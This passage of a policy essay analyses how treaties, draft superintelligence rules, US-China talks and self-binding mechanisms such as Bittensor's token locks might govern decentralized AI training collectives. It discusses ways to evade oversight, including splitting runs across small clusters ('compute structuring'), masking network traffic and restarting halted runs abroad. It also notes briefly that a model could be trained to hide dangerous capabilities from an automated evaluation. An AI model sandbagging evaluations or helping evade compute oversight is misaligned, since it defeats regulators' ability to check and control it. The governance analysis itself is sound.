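- The host state may not know about the run. It could hardly miss a large data center, but it might have no idea what a few rented servers were doing.
- Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding at all for activity on computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included it only as a voluntary norm.

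So the existing duty would cover few training runs. A treaty could remove most of the doubt by naming the forbidden conduct and requiring each party to look for it.

### Countries that do not join

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, Brazil would not be obliged to enforce it. Brazil could accept a duty in writing without joining the treaty. A rule that nearly all states follow can also become customary law, but that usually takes years.

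Some outsiders accept a treaty's rules voluntarily. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give the example of Taiwan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. Persuasion has limits, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same.

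### Three ways to make states answer for private actors

States have already agreed to answer for private activity in other dangerous fields. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article VI | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it binds | Those that joined | Those that joined | All UN members |
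| Main duty | Authorize private space activities, supervise them continuously and take responsibility for them | Make the convention's bans part of criminal law, for everyone on the state's territory and for its citizens abroad | Forbid private groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and control related materials |
| When a private group breaks the rules | The state is responsible for the activity | The state is responsible if it failed to legislate or enforce | The state is responsible if it failed to legislate or enforce |

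The Outer Space Treaty is the strictest, because it makes a state answer for its private satellite operators as well as its own space agency, whether or not it effectively controls them. This works because launches are few, expensive and easy to see. A run like INTELLECT-1 could fit the same pattern, with the United States licensing Prime Intellect and supervising the training. An open network would be much harder to fit, because the treaty assigns supervision to "the appropriate State", and a run with contributors in twenty countries might have twenty candidates. Under a related convention, states that launch an object together can each owe the full compensation for damage it causes. A country whose residents supplied 2% of a run's computing power would probably respond to a rule like that by banning them from taking part.

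The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for collectives because each state would police its own part of a training run, and nobody would have to decide which state the whole run belongs to. The Convention's rule covering citizens abroad would also apply to an engineer who moved overseas and kept coordinating the run. Parties must give one another legal assistance, which would help police trace a contributor through a foreign cloud company.

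Chemical weapons are easier to define than forbidden training, though. The convention bans them completely, whereas the same GPU work may be legal in a small run and illegal in a large one, and a contributor may not know the total. A training treaty could make it an offense to contribute to any run above a modest size unless its coordinator had registered the planned total. Contributors would then only have to check whether the run was registered. A network without an operator could not register, so contributing to its runs above that size would always be illegal.

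The domestic law would also have to say clearly whom it covered. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car and door handle of a woman who'd had an affair with her husband, and prosecutors charged her under the US statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the statute to reach such a local crime. A court could similarly doubt that a law against superintelligence was meant to reach a hobbyist with one graphics card.

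Resolution 1540 binds even states that have not joined the two treaties, because UN members have agreed in advance to obey the Security Council's binding decisions. Its definition of a non-state actor includes individuals, so a group would be covered even if it never registered. A similar resolution on AI training would require the Council to find a threat to international peace, which would be hard to argue for a model like Covenant-72B. It would also need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. More than twenty years after Resolution 1540 was adopted, many states have still not passed all the laws it requires.

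For training runs, the best starting point would be duties like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, plus licensing for any coordinators. A resolution could later extend the rules to everyone if the major powers came to see large private runs as a common danger.

### A US–China limit in practice

Suppose the United States and China each promise to stop training runs above 10^24 FLOP under their jurisdiction. A collective then starts a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which it expects to finish in 100 days. The coordinator is an American company. Forty percent of the computing power is in the United States, 10% is in China, and the rest is in twenty other states. The two governments discover the run on day 40, when it has used 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

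The treaty's limit has to apply to the whole training run. By the planned finish, the machines in the United States would have performed 8 × 10^23 FLOP and those in China 2 × 10^23. If each country counted only the work done on its own territory, both could say that nobody had passed the limit.

The American government's best move is to order the coordinator to stop. If the coordinator controls admission and data, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1, the whole run ends, including the half in countries that have not signed the treaty. The United States hardly needs China's help in this case. The treaty mainly gives it a promise that China will order Chinese coordinators to stop as well.

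Switching off machines achieves less. The table assumes that progress is proportional to computing power and that nobody replaces the lost machines.

| Machines switched off on day 40 | Share still running | Days until the run passes 10^24 FLOP | Days until it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 60 |
| China's | 90% | 11 | 67 |
| The United States' | 60% | 17 | 100 |
| Both countries' | 50% | 20 | 120 |
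| Both countries', and those of American firms abroad (15%) | 35% | 29 | 171 |
| Both countries', and those in other states with 30% | 20% | 50 | 300 |

The delays would probably be shorter in practice, because a network's last few contributors add less than its first few, so losing some contributors would slow training less than their shares imply. The fifth row also depends on cooperation. The United States could order American cloud firms to shut off their servers in a country such as Ireland, but Irish law might limit what the firms could do to their customers.

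Even if the coordinator obeys, a team in Brazil could restart the run from day 40, as long as contributors hold complete copies of the model and the data is public. Using the same foreign machines, the team would finish in another 120 days. The United States and China would both have kept their policing promises, and Brazil would have broken none. If the two governments had instead guaranteed that no such model would exist, both would be in breach.

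If the collective had no coordinator, and automatic rules admitted nodes and paid them in tokens, the American government would have to look for individual machines. If it shut down 90% of those on its territory and China shut down 80% of those on its own, the collective would lose 44% of its computing power. The remaining 56% would finish the job in about 107 days.

The network might then recover. If it paid out a fixed number of tokens each day, the remaining contributors would each earn almost 1.8 times as many as before, which would attract newcomers in other countries. The two governments could weaken this incentive by forbidding banks and exchanges under their jurisdiction to deal in the token. If its price fell by half, each contributor's larger payout would be worth less than before. Restricting trade in the token might therefore do more than seizing a few more machines, although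 it would not affect volunteers.

The coordinator's location matters more here than the two countries' combined share of the hardware. The United States and China would have only the slower options in the table if the same company were based in Brazil. They could offer Brazil something in return for its help or threaten it with sanctions, but the treaty would give them no authority there.

### A draft treaty's answer to small clusters

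The limit in this example comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until it is safe. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22. Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run would all have needed approval. Consilience's original plan, at nearly five times the upper limit, would have been illegal.

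Under the proposal, each country would make all three promises: to refrain from forbidden training, to prevent it within its jurisdiction, and to help other members stop it elsewhere, or at least not obstruct them. Members could not guarantee that no forbidden training would occur, but they would agree to work toward that goal.

The draft's treatment of hardware is stricter on collectives than it first appears. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one group if they share a site or have very fast connections, but also if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Without those words, most collectives would escape, because a home internet connection is far slower than the draft's limit of 25 gigabits per second. Converting earlier runs into H100s gives the following results:

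| Machines | Equivalent H100s | Above the limit of 16? |
|---|---|---|
| One INTELLECT-1 node (eight H100s) | 8 | No |
| INTELLECT-1 at its largest (14 nodes) | 112 | Yes |
| Pluralis's 2026 network | about 40 | Yes |
| One Covenant-72B contributor (eight B200s) | 18 | Yes |
| Covenant-72B's accepted contributors on average | at least 309 | Yes |

The definition covers these networks, but governments may struggle to find them. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They chose a threshold of 16 chips partly because a group that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Decentralized training weakens that safeguard because twenty hidden groups of 16 could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 37 days under the same optimistic assumptions. At the efficiency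 that Covenant-72B seems to have achieved, they would need nearly six months.

Kryś and colleagues call splitting a run to avoid oversight "compute structuring". They suggest that monitoring how much data a group of machines exchanges, and with which internet addresses, might reveal it, but note that participants could delay their exchanges to hide the pattern. A treaty would have to let cloud companies in different countries compare records. Ansari finds that the technical checks best suited to a treaty, including cryptographic proof of what a training run did, are the least developed. Ansari's more modest goal is equipment that shows when somebody has tampered with it, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

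The approval process is also designed for training at a single site. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present at "the training facility", inspect the code and data, and agree in writing before training began. A collective has no such facility. Its contributors could move their machines into a monitored data center and keep using them remotely, which the draft suggests for small clusters, but the run would lose much of what made it decentralized. The team could also make only small changes that the coalition had approved beforehand. Under that rule, Covenant AI might have had to wait for permission when it extended its schedule partway through.

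A collective that improved somebody else's model would face a separate limit. For models trained before the treaty, the draft forbids further training above 10^23 FLOP, however large the original was. Under the EU's one-third guideline, a collective could use 1,700 times that much compute on a model the size of Grok 4 before taking on a provider's duties. But the draft would require no approval for work below 10^22 FLOP. That is enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens, which could be enough to teach it a dangerous skill.

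A fixed limit also would not stay safe for long. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, two H100s could do in two years what 16 can do now. The draft therefore restricts some research as well as training, including research that would make violations harder to detect. Methods like SparseLoCo, which make scattered machines more useful, could plausibly fall under that restriction. This would be a serious burden, since Covenant AI's engineers might be barred from publishing a better way to connect computers that they could still legally own.

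The draft takes a sensible approach to work divided between countries. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee in another operates chips in a third. If the research were restricted, each of the three states would have to stop the part within its own jurisdiction. The same rule would suit a training run with no home state.

Inspections would be less reliable. Any party could request an urgent inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but every member of the executive council would have to consent. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also allows only 20 such inspections per country each year, fewer than the number of sites in a large collective, so domestic police would have to do most of the searching.

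The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out, and it allows sanctions and stronger measures to disrupt dangerous projects. Refusing to sell is compatible with the rule that treaties do not bind outsiders, because it limits only what members do. Sabotaging computers in a country that had not joined would be much harder to justify. Cutting off chip sales would also work slowly, since existing chips last for several years and Covenant-72B took three months to train. Ansari warns that the restriction will become less effective as more countries learn to make advanced chips.

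Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement at the time of writing. They suggest starting with steps that build trust. They also argue that under a pact between the United States and China alone, developers elsewhere would catch up after only a couple of years.

### Pacing proposals and developers that are not companies

The 2026 proposals to slow AI development are mostly about large companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories, let the government block risky training, and require a wait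 of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

Evaluators could work with a coordinating team such as Covenant AI's, although they would see little of what contributors did on their own machines. A waiting period only works if someone decides when the next model begins, and a network without an operator may have no such person. The power to block training could cover a collective if the law defined a developer broadly, as New York's does by including a "group of persons acting in concert". Leaving collectives out is reasonable while they are so far behind the frontier, but it would become a serious gap if companies had to wait while a collective could build on their published models without waiting.

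### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit training. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were not part of those talks. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's US state visit, the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

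In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Another report on the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), states that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

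Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work. As Bessent described it, the agreement concerns the two states' own use of AI, so it is closest to abstention and places no obligations on private developers.

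Relations could also get worse. After the summit, analysts identified new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

The incident channel could be useful against a collective even without a treaty on training. Suppose American officials learn that a training run with nodes in the United States and China is building a tool to attack power grids. They could send China the locations of the Chinese nodes. China could then no longer claim ignorance, the defense that failed for Albania in the *Corfu Channel* case.

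## Whether a collective can bind itself

A state can promise to police its own territory, but a promise about a whole training run would have to come from the collective. Others could rely on that promise only if it were a credible commitment, which has three requirements:

1. Somebody is able to make the promise and carry it out.
2. Outsiders can see whether that party keeps it.
3. Breaking it costs that party something.

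A builder who promises to finish a house by June meets all three by leaving $10,000 with a lawyer, who will pay it to the customer if the house is late. The table applies the same test to a promise to keep a training run below a certain size.

| Case | Who could make the promise | How outsiders could check | What a breach could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Published code, data and checkpoints | Customers and investors, and lawsuits if the promise is in a contract |
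| Psyche | Nous Research, for runs it coordinates | The run's record on Solana and uploaded checkpoints | The same |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, while it coordinated the run | The accepted updates and number of rounds | The team's reputation and any money it had put at stake |
| Network without an operator | The founders, by fixing a rule in the code before launch | The network's public records | Nothing for founders who have left; contributors could lose deposits |

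Prime Intellect is best placed to make a credible commitment, because it can stop its own runs and has a valuable business to lose. A commitment made in a blog post would be weak, since the company could change its mind and lose only some goodwill. A clause in its contracts with investors or large customers would give them grounds to sue if it broke the commitment.

### What the groups have promised so far

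The best-known voluntary promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they handle severe risks. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had joined by February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 had published frameworks by December 2025.

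Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI were not among the 20. They were also not among the 22 companies that had signed all or part of the EU's voluntary code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Covenant AI would not have to be near the frontier to sign, because any provider of a general-purpose model can use the code's chapters on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

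Prime Intellect does not appear to have published a safety policy or a rule for stopping a run. Its *Security Policy* explains how to report flaws in its website and other online systems. When it released INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect (2025) reported scores in areas such as mathematics and code, and published the tests so that others could repeat them. Covenant AI's published scores for Covenant-72B also measure general ability. Such scores reveal little about whether a model would help someone attack a power grid.

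METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 companies with a frontier safety policy, and Nous and Covenant AI were not among them. The count predates Covenant-72B. Their absence is also weak evidence of carelessness, because these policies are mainly for companies whose models are far more capable than theirs.

A sample policy that METR wrote for developers below the frontier would suit a collective better. The developer promises to test its models for hazardous abilities, such as advanced hacking, during development, before release and after release. It also promises to have safeguards ready before a model gains those abilities. For an open-weight model, the test before release matters most, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. A collective that starts from a strong open-weight model has the most reason to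 adopt such a policy.

Signing a pledge would not be enough to make it credible. In September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions.

### Rules written into the software

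A collective could also write a promise into its software, so that breaking the promise would require changing the code. How firmly this binds the collective depends on who can change that code. Nous Research and Covenant AI could each change the training software for their own runs.

Bittensor's blockchain has a more formal procedure. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)* describes an August 2026 upgrade that an automated system had approved and that needed only the signature of the Triumvirate, the network's three keyholders. Anyone could build the software from the published code and check that it matched the proposed version byte for byte, but outsiders had no vote on the upgrade.

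Founders could make a rule permanent by giving up the power to change it, but they could not then correct a badly chosen limit. Contributors could still copy the code, delete the rule and start a new network. How much that would matter depends on the rule.

A compute cap is the easiest rule to automate. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, a contract could enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP by ending the run after about 2.3 trillion tokens. But contributors could copy the last checkpoint, reset the counter and train on another 2.3 trillion. Each run would stay under the cap, but the final model would have used about twice the computation it allows. To prevent this, the new contract would have to count the computation already used on the starting weights, and the people who wanted to continue would enter that figure themselves.

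Requiring an evaluation before a checkpoint's release is harder, because each Covenant-72B contributor had a complete copy of the model after every round and could have published it before the evaluation. A stronger rule would block the next round until an outside evaluator approved the checkpoint. Contributors could then continue only by leaving the official run, but whoever controlled the software could still replace the evaluator. An automatic test would make an evaluator unnecessary, but contributors who knew the questions could train the model to hide what it can do. Pluralis's design suits an evaluation requirement best, because each contributor holds only a slice of the model.

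A vote to halt needs to be quick. Bittensor's planned voting system covers changes to the network, not individual training runs. The Triumvirate would have seven days to vote on a change. Reviewers would then have one or two days to cancel it, and it would take effect unless at least 51% objected. If a vote to halt Covenant-72B had taken seven days, contributors could have completed another 480 rounds, nearly 8% of the run. Pausing the run during the vote would prevent this, but opponents could then delay training by repeatedly calling votes.

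One draft proposal for Bittensor would discourage frivolous votes by requiring a deposit. *BIT-8008* (Teixeira, 2025) would give more voting power to people who lock their tokens for longer, up to four years. In a summary posted under the name 0xVonBismarck, Teixeira explains that these voters could remove a subnet's owner and auction the subnet's place on the network. The buyer could presumably resume the training, so the process is closer to a forced sale than a halt.

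Contributors could also ignore a vote and continue from their own copies, but they might lose their pay. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* explains that a validator or the Triumvirate can already reduce a subnet's income by destroying rewards meant for contributors. A breakaway network would need a new token that somebody wanted to buy. This would seriously hinder people who train models for money, but it would not stop volunteers.

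### Bittensor's locked tokens

The most developed attempt to bind a network's operators is BIT-0011, a Bittensor proposal known as Conviction. On the night Covenant AI left, Jacob Steeves wrote that Bittensor "will invent lock-based subnet ownership", according to The Block. *BIT-0011* (gztensor, 2025) had already proposed this the previous July, and developers gave the proposal its current number and name in April 2026.

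Each Bittensor subnet has its own token, called alpha, and the subnet's owner received 18% of the new tokens. Nobody could replace an owner, so a team could abandon its subnet and still receive tokens. Steeves told a community call that he wanted to close this gap, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers*.

Under the new system, people lock alpha in support of an account, either their own or someone else's. This earns the account a score, called conviction, which grows toward the locked amount. If t is the number of days since the lock began,

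conviction = locked amount × (1 − e^(−t/43))

A perpetual lock holds all the tokens until the owner chooses to release them. Locking 100 tokens this way gives a score of 50 after 30 days and 95 after 129 days. By default, tokens instead start unlocking immediately, with half of them free after 90 days, and the score peaks at about 58 on day 71. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction and locked stake* explains that ending a perpetual lock creates a public record and begins the same gradual release. Investors therefore get a warning before an owner can sell everything.

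Conviction can also change who owns a subnet that is at least a year old. A challenger's score must be higher than the owner's and exceed 18% of the eligible alpha. Eligible alpha excludes tokens that the protocol owns or has destroyed. If there are 1 million eligible tokens and a challenger puts 200,000 into a perpetual lock, the challenger's score would pass the 180,000 threshold after about 100 days. But the owner's locks count in full immediately, so the owner could wait until the final week and then lock 200,000 tokens to stay ahead.

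Bittensor adopted the system in stages. The first version, in May 2026, recorded locks but could not transfer ownership, according to TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping*. GitHub still listed BIT-0011 as an open draft in June. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) announced that transfers became possible in July, once total conviction on a subnet exceeded 10% of its alpha. An August upgrade accidentally made takeovers cheaper, and the present 18% rule replaced it on August 14, according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026).

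No takeover was close at that point. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) found that the owner had the highest score on all 88 subnets that were old enough. The median takeover under the new rule would have cost 3,915 TAO, the network's main token, or about $1.15 million at the price in April just after Covenant AI left. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* predicts that the system will matter mainly for subnets whose owners have stopped paying attention.

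Bittensor chose 18% because it matched the owner's share of new tokens. That reason stopped applying about two months later, in October, when Bittensor let owners set their share anywhere from 0 to 33%, according to its *Releases*. A rule that three keyholders can revise this often is a weak commitment, even if each change was sensible.

BIT-0011 also covers very little of what people might want a training network to promise:

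- It places no limit on the size of a model, its data or its release, and requires no evaluation.
- Owners do not have to lock anything, so one who keeps all their tokens free can sell without warning.
- It does not restrict the Triumvirate, which can change the rules for locks and takeovers.
- A new owner does not automatically control the training. Steeves pointed out that validators could refuse to cooperate with a hostile one.

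TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday’s Novelty Search* reports further objections from a critic on another community call. An owner could lock just enough to fend off challengers, collect rewards and leave slowly. If traders could bet on alpha falling, an owner could offset losses on locked tokens this way. Someone who disliked a subnet could also bribe its token holders to replace the owner.

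Locking tokens may discourage caution, because an owner with a lot of locked alpha loses money if halting a dangerous run makes the price fall. A better incentive would be a safety deposit of tokens that the owner forfeits for breaking a stated rule. Software could enforce a compute cap this way using the network's own records, but a person would probably have to judge whether an evaluation had been honest.

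### When another team takes over

Supporters of self-binding can point out that a collective's promises are easier to check than a private company's. Covenant-72B's contributors could have estimated the run's total compute to within 12% without the team's help, so they would have noticed if it had gone far beyond a promised cap. They could then have withdrawn their GPUs, which would have hurt the team if enough contributors had left together.

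A collective's promise does not bind whoever continues its work. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, other people restarted its subnets from public code. If Covenant AI had promised to test every model before release, these successors could have skipped the tests without breaking any promise of their own, though the public records would have shown that they had skipped them.

A license could require anyone who continues training a model to evaluate it first. This might bind successors, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The condition would probably also disqualify the provider from the EU's open-source exemption. It would not cover the copies of Covenant-72B already released, and anonymous successors would be hard to sue.

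A team can make its promise harder to escape by keeping checkpoints private until an evaluation is finished and giving each contributor only a slice of the model. A breakaway group then has much less to continue from. But contributors would have to trust one company with the whole model, which many of them joined a collective to avoid.
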